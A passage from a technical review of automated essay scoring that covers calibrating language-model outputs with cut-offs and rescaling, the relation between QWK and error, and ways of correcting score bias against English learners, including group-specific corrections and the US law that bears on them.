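Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used this kind of search to correct prompted language models. They had 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) grade 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. Since each model gives only a whole number, they built a continuous output by regression, from the average grade of the three best models and the logarithm of the essay's word count. They used the same calibration essays for the regression and the cut-offs, which is less risky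 with three coefficients than with a neural network's millions of parameters. One set of 100 calibration essays gave

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,(\text{average model grade}) + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

with cut-offs at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. Its output was 3.68, which exceeds three cut-offs, so it received a 4. Human raters had given it a 5, so the correction halved the error without removing it.

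Rounding would also have given that essay a 4, but it would score other essays differently. With the fitted cut-offs, an output of 4.2 earns a 5 instead of a 4, and an output of 1.7 earns a 1 instead of a 2. The fitted cut-offs are 0.80 apart on average instead of 1, so they have about the same effect as stretching the outputs by 25% before rounding.

### Rounding, rescaling, matching and searching

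Rounding needs no calibration data, and many research systems use it. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) describes a model with outputs between 0 and 1. The researchers convert these outputs to each test's scale and round them to the nearest valid score. For the three TOEFL bands (low, medium and high), they use fixed cut-offs of 2.25 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. With fixed cut-offs, a model whose outputs cluster in the middle will label too many essays medium.

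Linear rescaling multiplies every output by one constant and adds another. Rounding the result is the same as applying evenly spaced cut-offs to the original outputs. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), which scores essays by having a language model compare them in pairs, rescales so that the lowest output in the batch becomes the bottom of the scale and the highest becomes the top. This requires no human scores, but it makes each grade depend on the other essays in the batch. It would grade the four essays above correctly, but if the batch also included a nearly blank essay with an output of 0.2, they would receive 2, 3, 4 and 4. A safer version chooses the two constants so that the rescaled outputs for the calibration set have the same average and standard deviation as the human scores.

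Distribution matching gives each grade to the same share of responses as the human raters did. If raters gave 8% of the calibration essays a 1, the lowest 8% of outputs become 1s. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) applies the method to language models that evaluate text. In symbols,

$$\text{score}(s) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_M(s)\big)$$

where F_M(s) is the share of calibration outputs at or below s, and the inverse of F_H finds the human score at the same position in the human distribution. The researchers fix this mapping before they apply it to new texts.

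The last three methods each recover every grade for the four essays, so these essays don't show how the methods differ. Suppose we add a fifth essay that the model overrates, with an output of 3.4 and a human grade of 3. The human grades, ordered by the model's output, are now 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3.

| Method | Cut-offs | Machine grades | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1.50, 2.50, 3.50 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.69 |
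| Linear rescaling (average and standard deviation) | 1.90, 2.59, 3.28 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.92 |
| Distribution matching | 1.85, 2.50, 3.35 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.81 |
| Direct search for the highest QWK | 1.80, 2.50, 3.10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.92 |

Distribution matching awards exactly one 4, as the raters did, but to the wrong essay. The search awards two 4s but makes only one error, while distribution matching makes two. The better choice depends on whether the programme cares more about the overall distribution of grades or about individual students. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that a form of distribution matching ranked first overall and reproduced the distribution of human ratings better than methods that correct each score separately. Their evidence comes from language models used as general-purpose judges, not from student work.

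Distribution matching also assumes that new students resemble those in the calibration set. For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Human marks at Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had almost the same average (62.5 and 62.6 out of 100), but their standard deviations were 11.2 and 6.8. A mapping that reproduced Manchester Metropolitan's distribution of marks would give Nottingham's students far too many very high and very low ones.

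### Better agreement and larger errors

Cut-offs can correct a model's use of the scale, but they cannot correct its ranking of the essays. The QWK formula makes the limit visible. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived a simpler definition of the statistic and used it to study how QWK relates to squared error and correlation. If r is the correlation between machine and human scores, the version of the formula for continuous scores becomes

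$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2\,s_M s_H}{s_M^2+s_H^2+(\bar M-\bar H)^2}$$

The fraction cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when the two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation. Perfect rescaling therefore raises QWK to r and no further. (Cut-offs can change r slightly, because they turn continuous outputs into whole grades.)

In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median model's grades had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. The fraction is then about 0.90, if we ignore any difference in averages, so removing the compression would raise the median QWK from 0.48 to about 0.54. That is still far below the customary 0.70. Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration limits this kind of scoring and model capacity does not, but their results for single models point the other way:

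| Scores used | Calibration essays | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no adjustment | 0 | 0.604 |
| Best single model, fitted cut-offs | 100 | 0.538 |
| Best single model, fitted cut-offs | 400 | 0.601 |
| Average of three models, fitted cut-offs | 100 | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, fitted cut-offs | 100 | 0.688 |
| Three models and essay length, fitted cut-offs | 100 | 0.758 |

Most of the improvement came from adding essay length, which changes how the essays are ranked. Fitted cut-offs did not improve the best single model, partly because it gave only whole-number scores. If a model gives a 3 to essays that raters graded 2, 3 and 4, no cut-off can separate them, and moving a cut-off past 3 regrades them all. Newer models may need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 without any on the first 50 essays, although with so few essays the confidence interval ran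 from 0.59 to 0.85.

A higher QWK can also come with larger errors. Let the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the machine scores a standard deviation of s, and both the same average. Then

$$\text{average squared error} = 1+s^2-2rs \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{QWK}=\frac{2rs}{1+s^2}$$

The average squared error is smallest when s equals r, so training on squared error compresses scores. QWK is largest when s equals 1. With a correlation of 0.5, stretching the scores from s = 0.5 to s = 1 raises QWK from 0.40 to 0.50 but also raises the average squared error from 0.75 to 1.00.

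Corsi and colleagues observed this trade-off on real marks. All three language models they tested overmarked the weakest assignments and undermarked the strongest. The researchers fitted a linear rescaling on 153 assignments and applied it unchanged to the other 608. For Claude Opus 4.6, QWK rose from 0.393 to 0.491, but the average error against the human marks grew from 7.39 marks to 7.58. A testing programme that reports only QWK would count this as a clear improvement and miss the slight increase in error.

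### When a few essays decide a cut-off

The search in step 4 can fit chance patterns in the calibration set. QWK changes only when a cut-off moves past an essay's output, so where outputs are sparse, many cut-offs give the same QWK. In the example of four essays, any lowest cut-off between 1.6 and 2.1 gives perfect agreement. A new essay with an output of 1.9 will receive a 2 if that cut-off is set at 1.8, but a 1 if it is set at 2.0.

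The problem is worst at the ends of the scale. Raters gave a 6 to only 10 of Rangel and Davalos's 1,000 essays, so a random calibration set of 100 contains one on average, and about 35% of such sets contain none. With 25 essays, about 78% of sets contain none. When a set contains just one, the top cut-off depends on the model's output for that essay and on whether the raters judged it correctly. The results for the best single model look like this kind of overfitting, since fitting the cut-offs on 100 essays lowered its QWK and fitting them on 400 roughly restored it.

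The search counts every essay equally, as ordinary training does, so the cut-offs mostly suit the larger group. English learners have especially little influence on the top cut-offs because few of them receive high human scores.

Developers can reduce overfitting by using more calibration essays, especially high- and low-scoring ones, or by fitting fewer numbers. Linear rescaling fits two constants however many grades there are, while a free search on a six-point scale fits five cut-offs. Developers can also choose settings using a measure other than QWK. Corsi and colleagues selected their prompts by root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error) because it was more stable than QWK in a small calibration set.

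Repeating the whole procedure on different random splits shows how much the result depends on chance. Rangel and Davalos did this 40 times for each calibration set size. With 400 calibration essays, the combination of models and essay length had an average QWK of 0.771, and 95% of the splits gave a QWK between 0.747 and 0.798. They also fitted the method on six essay topics and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each topic in turn. The average QWK was 0.74, but two of the seven topics fell below 0.70, so cut-offs fitted on some topics need checking on a new one.

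### What shared cut-offs do to subgroups

Shared cut-offs can restore the grades that strong writers in every group lose to compression. Whether they also reduce differences between groups depends on which average the model pulls scores towards. In the earlier invented example, English learners average 2.5, other students 3.2, and everyone together 3.1. The model pulls each score 20% of the way towards an average. The developer then increases each output's distance from 3.1 by a quarter, which has the same effect as setting the cut-offs closer together. The table gives the results before conversion to whole grades.

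| Model pulls scores towards | Average error, English learners | Average error, others | Shortfall of English learners at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average, before stretching | +0.12 | −0.02 | 0 |
| The overall average, after stretching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The writer's group average, before stretching | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| The writer's group average, after stretching | −0.15 | +0.025 | 0.175 |

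The correction is perfect in the first case but makes matters worse in the second, where the gap between the groups' average machine scores grows from 0.70 to 0.875 and English learners fall further behind others at every human score. The audit of XLNet found a shortfall at equal human scores on every topic, as in the second case. If group-average shrinkage caused that shortfall, stretching XLNet's scores would have made it slightly larger.

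A single cut-off can still be moved to help particular students. Continue with the model that pulls scores towards each group's average, and suppose that its outputs vary around their expected values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. Essays that raters graded 5 have an average output of 4.50 if an English learner wrote them and 4.64 otherwise. For essays graded 4, the averages are 3.70 and 3.84. The shares that receive at least a 5 from the machine are:

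| Shared cut-off for a 5 | Human grade 5, English learners | Human grade 5, others | Human grade 4, English learners | Human grade 4, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 (rounding) | 50% | 64% | 2% | 5% |
| 4.17 | 80% | 88% | 12% | 20% |
| 4.00 | 89% | 95% | 23% | 34% |

Lowering the cut-off from 4.50 to 4.00 gives a 5 to many English learners whose essays raters graded 5 but whose scores would otherwise round down to 4. Among students whose essays raters graded 5, the gap between the groups in the share receiving a 5 narrows from 14 percentage points to about 5. But more students now also receive a 5 for essays that raters graded 4. This happens more often in the other group, and the gap among these students widens from about 3 points to 12. No single cut-off removes both gaps, because the outputs for equally good essays still differ by 0.14 between the groups.

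Under shared cut-offs, two students with the same model output always receive the same grade. If an English learner and another student both have an output of 4.2, but raters gave the English learner a 5 and the other student a 4, the machine grade must be wrong for at least one of them. Grading both correctly would require a better model or a rule that uses other information about the students, such as separate cut-offs for each group.

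Lowering a cut-off can widen a gap in outcomes without harming anyone. Suppose a programme lowers the cut-off for a 4 from 3.5 to 3.3, and 6% of English learners and 12% of other students have outputs between those points. Every regraded student gains, but the gap in the share of students with at least a 4 shifts by six percentage points in the other students' favour.

*Impact of Different Performance Assessment Cut Scores on Student Promotion* (Wang, Niemi and Wang, 2007) examined whether changing the pass mark on human-scored tests affected some groups of students differently from others. The study, conducted for CRESST, a research centre on testing at the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed 227,817 students' results on language arts performance assessments. It used a regression that accounts for students' backgrounds to compare groups' chances of passing with a required score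 of 2 and with a required score of 3. The choice made no difference to how the groups compared, except that immigrant students were more likely to pass than native students when the required score was 3 and equally likely when it was 2.

The study shows that moving a pass mark shared by all groups can change one group's relative chances of passing and leave the others' unchanged. This is only indirect evidence about automated scoring. Moving a pass mark does not change the scores that raters have already given, so it cannot affect their accuracy, whereas moving a model's cut-offs changes the scores themselves.

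### The origin of the proposal

*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) proposes a "regression-based system with adjusted cut-off points" to reduce subgroup bias but does not test one. It cites *Mapping Between Hidden States and Features to Validate Automated Essay Scoring Using DeBERTa Models* (Ormerod, 2022) in support.

That earlier work uses regression for a different purpose, according to its abstract. Ormerod trained DeBERTa models, which are language models in the same family as BERT, to score essays. Ormerod then fitted linear models to their hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. The linear models approximated features listed in a rubric, particularly errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation, and Ormerod measured how much each feature contributed to the predicted score. This helps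 explain scores and check that they rest on relevant qualities of the writing. The abstract contains nothing about cut-offs, subgroups or bias, so the citation is weak support for adjusted cut-offs as a remedy. At most, the method could help a developer identify which features lower a group's scores.

*Short-answer scoring with ensembles of pretrained language models* (Ormerod, 2022) bears more directly on average error. Ormerod trained 13 language models and one feature-based model on ten short-answer questions, then combined the best two or three language models. A logistic regression, fitted on separate development data, turned the models' probabilities into a final score. Averaged over the ten questions, the overall human–machine SMD was 0.031 for the combination of two models and 0.035 for the combination of three, compared with 0.063 to 0.078 for the three models on their own. On the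 fourth question, the best two models had SMDs of 0.221 and 0.208, both above the customary limit of 0.15, but combining them reduced the SMD to 0.093.

Combining models may not be the whole reason. The logistic regression recalibrates on new data, which could have corrected a model's average error without a second model. One large single model, ALBERT, had an average SMD of only 0.026, lower than either combination. These SMDs are for all students together, and Ormerod reports none for subgroups.

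Fink, Gombert and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Rater Model Approach for Integrating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, combined several engines using a hierarchical rater model. The model treats each engine as a rater with its own severity and consistency, and uses all their scores to estimate the score the essay deserves. On a university writing test, the combination was about as accurate as the best single engine and had less differential item functioning.

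That term usually describes a question on which students of equal ability do better or worse depending on their group. Fink and colleagues compared human scoring with automated scoring, so their result means that the rating items functioned more similarly under the two kinds of scoring. An engine could do well on this comparison and still score English learners too low, if it scored the much larger number of other students slightly too high.

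## Using different cut-offs or corrections for different groups

If a machine tends to score English learners lower than human raters do, a developer can add a correction to its outputs for those students or give them separate cut-offs. The phrase "adjusted cut-off points" in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* could mean either separate cut-offs or ones shared by all students. Separate cut-offs can remove errors that shared ones cannot, but they make a grade depend on the student's group as well as on the writing.

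### Estimating a correction by regression

The developer runs the scoring model on a calibration set of human-scored responses and fits

$$H = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 G + b_3\,(M \times G)$$

where H is the human score, M is the machine's output, and G is 1 for English learners and 0 for everyone else. The last two coefficients describe how the groups differ:

- b₂ is the intercept difference. If b₃ is zero, b₂ is the number of extra points that raters gave English learners, on average, compared with other students who had the same machine output.
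- b₃ is the slope difference. If it is not zero, the size of the machine's error changes along the scale.

Suppose the fit gives b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.2 and b₃ = 0. The outputs are right on average for other students and 0.2 points too low for English learners, so the developer adds 0.2 to every English learner's output. Lowering all the cut-offs for English learners by 0.2 has the same effect, because M + 0.2 exceeds a cut-off c whenever M exceeds c − 0.2. An English learner then needs an output of 3.3 to score a 4, while other students still need 3.5.

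When the slope differs between groups, the correction has to vary along the scale. Suppose instead that b₂ = −0.1 and b₃ = 0.1. The correction for an English learner is then −0.1 + 0.1M, which is zero at an output of 1, 0.2 at an output of 3, and 0.4 at an output of 5. The negative b₂ is misleading on its own because it is the correction at an output of zero, which is off the scale. Subtracting 3 from every output before fitting would make b₂ the correction at the middle of the scale.

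| Lowest output for a grade of | Other students | English learners, constant correction of 0.2 | English learners, correction rising with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.30 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 5.30 | 5.09 |

A correction that increases with the score suits a model that scores weaker English learners correctly but stronger ones too low. A constant correction would raise the weaker learners' scores unnecessarily and still leave the strongest learners' scores too low.

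Slope differences are hard to detect. *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* (Austin and French, 2020) cites research in which standard tests detected them less than 10% of the time under conditions common in social science, even in samples as large as 400. A non-significant b₃ is therefore poor evidence that a constant correction is enough.

Austin and French also tested both kinds of correction on educational data, though not on automated scoring. They predicted the mathematics scores of 485,490 students in 68 countries and regions from the students' confidence in their own mathematical ability. A single equation for everyone differed from each country's own regression line by 7.8% on average. Correcting the intercepts reduced this difference to 4.2%, and correcting the slopes as well reduced it to 3.2%. The corrections did not help in 11 countries and regions,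 where the original difference was small. Austin and French calculated the corrections and the separate regression lines from the same students' data, so their results show how closely the corrections reproduce separate equations, but not how well they would work for new students. They do not recommend using the corrections without further evaluation, partly because of the legal implications.

### A bias the regression cannot find

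The regression compares students with equal machine outputs, whereas the audits of XLNet and GPT-4o compared students with equal human scores. The two comparisons can give different results.

The invented model described earlier pulls each score 20% of the way towards the average for the writer's group. If its outputs scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.4, and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the regression gives b₁ = 1 and zero for the other three coefficients. In both groups, students with an output of 4.5 have an average human score of 4.5, so the regression makes no correction. Yet among essays that raters graded 5, English learners' outputs still average 4.50 and other students' average 4.64.

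In the invented model, equal scores predict equal outcomes in every group. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) call this property sufficiency in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, a study of credit-style scores. They note that ordinary training often produces it without any fairness constraint, especially when the inputs reveal the group.

Adding 0.14 to the English learners' machine scores would equalise the groups at every human score. It would also raise their average machine score to 2.64, above their human average of 2.50. The correction should therefore be zero if the aim is equal average error, or 0.14 if the aim is equal scores for equal work. The developer has to choose the aim before estimating the correction.

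### Thresholds that equalise error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave a general method for the second aim. They define equalised odds as a condition on a yes-or-no decision:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0,\, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1,\, Y = y), \qquad y = 0, 1$$

Ŷ is the decision, A is the group and Y is the true outcome. In scoring, Y could be whether raters gave an essay at least a 5, and Ŷ whether the machine did. Equalised odds then requires that essays the raters scored 5 or higher have the same chance of getting at least a 5 from the machine in both groups, and that the same holds for essays the raters scored lower. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that covers only the essays the raters scored 5 or higher.

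A developer would apply the method to one grade boundary at a time:

1. For each group and each possible cut-off, calculate the share of deserving essays above the cut-off and the share of undeserving essays above it.
2. Find the pairs of shares that every group can reach, and choose the pair with the lowest total cost of errors.
3. Give each group the cut-off that produces those shares.

In the invented example, everyone first has the same cut-off of 4.50. Among students whose essays raters graded 5, 50% of English learners and 64% of other students receive an automated score of 5. Lowering only the English learners' cut-off to 4.36 raises their share to 64%. With the lower cut-off, about 5% of the essays that raters graded 4 receive an automated 5 in each group.

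This example works because the model is equally precise for both groups. Suppose the standard deviation of the English learners' outputs is 0.6 instead of 0.4. A cut-off of 4.29 would still give a 5 to 64% of their essays that raters graded 5, but it would also give a 5 to 16% of those that raters graded 4, compared with 5% for other students. Fixed cut-offs may then be unable to satisfy equalised odds without losing too much accuracy. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two cut-offs and deciding the cases between them at random. In effect, this makes decisions worse for the group that the model ranks well until they match those for the group it ranks badly. A school would find it hard to defend a grade that depended on chance. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it needs only one fixed cut-off per group.

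Equal opportunity is also harder to apply to grades, because "at least a 4" covers essays of different quality. Suppose a machine gives at least a 4 to 70% of essays that raters graded 4 and to 95% of those they graded 5, regardless of who wrote them. If 80% of the English learners' essays in these two grades are 4s and 20% are 5s, the machine passes 75% of them. If the other students' essays are split equally between the two grades, it passes 82.5%. Equal-opportunity thresholds would lower the English learners' cut-off to close this gap, even though the machine already treats essays with the same human score equally. Comparing the groups at each human score avoids this mistake but leaves fewer essays for each estimate.

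Hardt and colleagues' evidence comes from credit, not education. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and calculated a lender's profit under different rules, as a share of the maximum possible:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all racial groups | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Same share of each group receives a loan | 69.8% |

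The order is useful, but the percentages depend on a lender's costs and do not apply to grading. Lenders can also check their predictions against records of who defaulted, whereas automated scores can be checked only against raters' judgement. Hardt and colleagues warn that a target can itself be biased, and thresholds fitted to biased human scores would reproduce that bias. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

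### Aligning the groups' score distributions

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, pursue equal outcomes through demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same distribution of predicted scores. Their method fits the groups' machine scores to one another, rather than to the distribution of human scores as in the distribution matching described earlier. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the method in three steps: estimating each group's distribution of outputs, finding a common distribution close to all of them, and moving each group's outputs to it with as little change as possible.

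The common distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions. For single scores, it is an average taken percentile by percentile:

$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big)$$

Here f(x,s) is the original output for a student in group s, and F gives the student's percentile within that group. Q gives the output at the same percentile in each group s′, and p is each group's share of all students.

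Suppose outputs average 2.5 for English learners and 3.2 for other students, and each group's outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One student in seven is an English learner. An English learner with an output of 3.0 is at about the 69th percentile of the group. Among other students, the 69th percentile is 3.7. Weighting these two values by group size gives a new score of (1/7)(3.0) + (6/7)(3.7) = 3.6. A student who is not an English learner and has an output of 3.7 also receives 3.6. Every English learner gains 0.6 points, every other student loses 0.1, and both groups now average 3.1.

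If the human averages are also 2.5 and 3.2, the original machine had no average error in either group. The alignment creates average errors of +0.6 and −0.1 and erases the whole difference that raters found. Some of that difference may reflect unequal schooling or unfair tasks, but some may reflect what students can currently do, which a school needs to know to teach them. The procedure cannot separate these causes because it uses only the trained model's outputs and group labels, not human scores.

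Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome differs between groups. They add that it allows a decision-maker to select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the selection rates match.

Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on several sets of student records. The models predicted grades from information about the students; they did not score written work. The results below are for random forests, which average many decision trees. The gap is the largest difference between two groups in the share of predictions at or below any one value.

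| Students | Predicted quantity | Groups | Rise in squared error | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,649 US law students | Grade average | Race | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 649 Portuguese pupils | Final grade | Gender | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 university students | First-semester average | Gender | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The method clearly achieves demographic parity, but it noticeably reduces accuracy. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) strengthens the mathematical case for it by presenting a version with the lowest possible worst-case error in a range of settings. But that error is the lowest only among methods that satisfy demographic parity, so the result is no reason to adopt parity as a goal for a test of achievement.

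Tied scores are a practical obstacle. The algorithm breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, which is harmless when scores are continuous and rarely equal. But when a language model returns only whole grades, hundreds of essays share a 3, and the random numbers would spread them over a wide range of percentiles. Two students in the same group with the same grade could then receive quite different adjusted scores.

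### Giving the model the students' group

A developer could also include each student's group in the scoring model's input and let the model learn how to use it. Ch'ng and Chua (2026) tried this in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, using DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Their data came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of about 24,000 student essays graded from 1 to 6, and they held back a fifth of it for testing.

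The researchers trained two versions of the model with the same settings. The first received the essay question followed by the student's text. The second also received a line of labels giving the student's economic status, disability status, English-learner status, gender, and race or ethnicity. QWK fell from 0.727 without the labels to 0.656 with them. The researchers then tested whether scoring errors differed between pairs of subgroups. They found no significant difference in 15 of 19 tests for the first model and 12 of 19 for the second. For English-learner status, among other characteristics, a significant difference appeared only with the labels.

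| | Human average | Machine average, text only | Machine average, text and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Other students | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Students with disabilities | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |
| Students without disabilities | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.26 |

Adding the labels raised every group's scores, by 0.17 points for English learners and 0.13 for others. The difference in average error between these two groups grew from 0.03 to 0.07 points, which is still small. Ch'ng and Chua conclude that the labels led the model to favour historically marginalised groups, but the averages support a weaker conclusion. Groups with lower human averages generally gained more, which would also happen if a less accurate model pulled everyone's scores towards one fairly high value without favouring any group as such.

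The cause of the lost accuracy is also uncertain. A drop of 0.07 in QWK is large for one added line of text. The researchers chose the training settings using the text-only model, which may have put the version with labels at a disadvantage. They also added all five labels at once. They propose removing the labels one at a time and testing other ways of combining them with the text.

The experiment is still a useful warning about this shortcut. Training rewarded the second model only for predicting human scores, not for using the labels to equalise errors. The result has little bearing on regression corrections or group thresholds, where the developer first measures an error and then decides how to remove it.

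### The case for group corrections, and the identical-essay objection

The best argument for a group correction is that it removes a measured error. If a large calibration set shows that an engine scores English learners on average 0.2 points lower than human raters do, reporting the uncorrected scores means knowingly giving those students lower grades than raters would. The correction requires no retraining and preserves any gap between groups in the raters' own scores.

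Hardt and colleagues argue that a correction gives the organisation using a model a reason to improve it. The correction shifts the losses caused by the model's mistakes from the group it predicts least accurately to the organisation. This argument fits a lender, who loses money on bad loans, better than a testing programme, because much of the harm from wrong grades falls on students and the schools that rely on the grades.

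Cognitive screening uses corrections for education. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) explains that healthy people with little schooling tend to score low, so a shared cut-off wrongly classifies them as impaired. Under certain assumptions, a correction equalises error rates across groups. The analogy with writing tests is limited because the screening correction removes the effect of a background factor that distorts the test. Command of English is part of what a writing test is meant to measure, and a similar correction could remove some of it.

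The main objection is that identical responses can receive different scores. Suppose an English learner and a classmate who is not one give identical short answers, and the engine's output for both is 3.4. If English learners receive a correction of 0.2, the first score becomes 3.6 and rounds to 4, while the classmate's rounds to 3. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) distinguishes fairness between groups from fairness between individuals, and the correction in this example violates the second.

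English learners with an output of 3.4 do earn higher human scores on average than other students with the same output, but this doesn't justify giving two identical answers different grades. If raters see only the text, they have no basis for scoring identical texts differently, so at least one of the grades is wrong. Group membership helps to predict the human score only because the engine fails to measure something in the writing. The correction applies the average effect of that omission to every English learner, including those whose writing the engine scored correctly. A model that measured the missing feature would help the right students without needing to know their group.

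Group labels also cause practical problems. The programme needs a label for every student when scoring, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the standard account of Hardt and colleagues' method assumes everyone's true group is known. In ASAP 2.0, 16.2% of essays have no record of disability status or economic disadvantage, and 1.8% have no record of English-learner status. English-learner status is also temporary, so a student whose school stops classifying them as an English learner would lose 0.2 points on the next essay even if it were just as good.

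Corrections estimated from small groups are imprecise. If scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for an estimated correction of 0.2 is about 0.14 to 0.26 with 400 English learners, but about 0 to 0.4 with 30. Distribution alignment needs even more data to guarantee a small gap between groups. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected gap between two groups' distributions is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. This worst-case limit is 0.30 for 400 students and reaches 0.10 only at about 3,600.

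Students also belong to several groups at once. An engine might score English learners 0.2 points too low and students with disabilities 0.15 points too low. Adding the two corrections for a student in both groups assumes that the errors are independent, which may be false. Estimating a separate correction for every combination of groups avoids this assumption but soon leaves too few essays for each one. ASAP 2.0 has five characteristics, with six categories for race and ethnicity and two for each of the others, which makes 96 combinations.

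### The law on group-adjusted scores

In the United States, Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code) makes it unlawful to change the results of employment-related tests because of a person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether by adjusting scores, setting different cut-offs or any other means. The rule applies to selecting or referring people for jobs and promotions, and it contains no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate.

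Congress was responding to race-norming, in which state employment offices gave applicants a general aptitude test and ranked them within their own racial or ethnic group. This resembles distribution alignment, since an applicant's standing within the group replaces a direct comparison with everyone. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter published by the National Academies, reports that the Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were legal and fair. The Labor Department ended the practice after the Act passed, according to JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race Norming*.

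Section 106 covers only employment-related tests, so it does not govern school tests. The Act applies it to employers, employment agencies, labour organisations, certain training committees and federal bodies. A school district must obey the section when testing job applicants, but not when grading its students' essays.

Educational tests come under broader rules. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public schools directly. Neither has a specific rule on adjusted scores or cut-offs. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions under these provisions, so a school would probably struggle to defend a correction based on race. The law is less settled on corrections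 for English learners. Schools already treat these students differently, for example by giving them extra support on tests, but English-learner status is closely connected with national origin, which Title VI protects.

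## Fitting one regression rule with a penalty for group error

A developer can also reduce group errors while scoring every student by the same formula. The developer gives less weight to the features of writing that cause errors in one group's scores, instead of adding points to those scores. The formula contains no group label, so two responses with the same ratings and features receive the same score. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) extended an older technique, best linear prediction, to develop this approach for high-stakes writing tests.

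### Best linear prediction

A human rating depends partly on which rater reads the essay. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy* (2026) uses the standard model, in which a rating H is the essay's true score T plus a random error. The errors average zero, so a model that predicts ratings with the smallest squared error also predicts true scores.

Best linear prediction estimates the true score from a weighted sum of everything known about the response:

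$$\hat T = a + w_0 H + w_1 X_1 + \dots + w_k X_k$$

Here H is the human rating, the X's are computer-measured features, such as grammatical errors per word, and a is a constant. The best weights minimize the average squared difference between the estimate and T. Nobody observes T, and regressing a rating on itself would give it a weight of 1. The developer therefore needs a second, independent rating for at least a sample of responses. The second rating contains the same true score but a different random error, so it can serve as the target.

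Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, showed that the result is a weighted average of two numbers: the rating itself, and the rating one would expect from the features alone. If L(X) is the expected rating, then

$$\hat T = w\,H + (1-w)\,L(X), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where τ² is the variance in true scores that the features fail to explain and σ² is the variance of the rating error. Unreliable raters make w smaller and uninformative features make it larger.

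Suppose true scores have a variance of 0.7, rating errors have a variance of 0.3, and the features explain all but 0.2 of the variance in true scores. The weight on the rating is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. Take an essay that a rater graded 5 and whose features suggest a 4.2, on a test where the average is 3.1:

| Estimate of the true score | This essay | Average squared error | Reduction in error |
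|---|---|---|---|
| The rating alone | 5.00 | 0.30 | 57% |
| The rating, pulled towards the overall average | 4.43 | 0.21 | 70% |
| The features alone | 4.20 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Best linear prediction | 4.52 | 0.12 | 83% |

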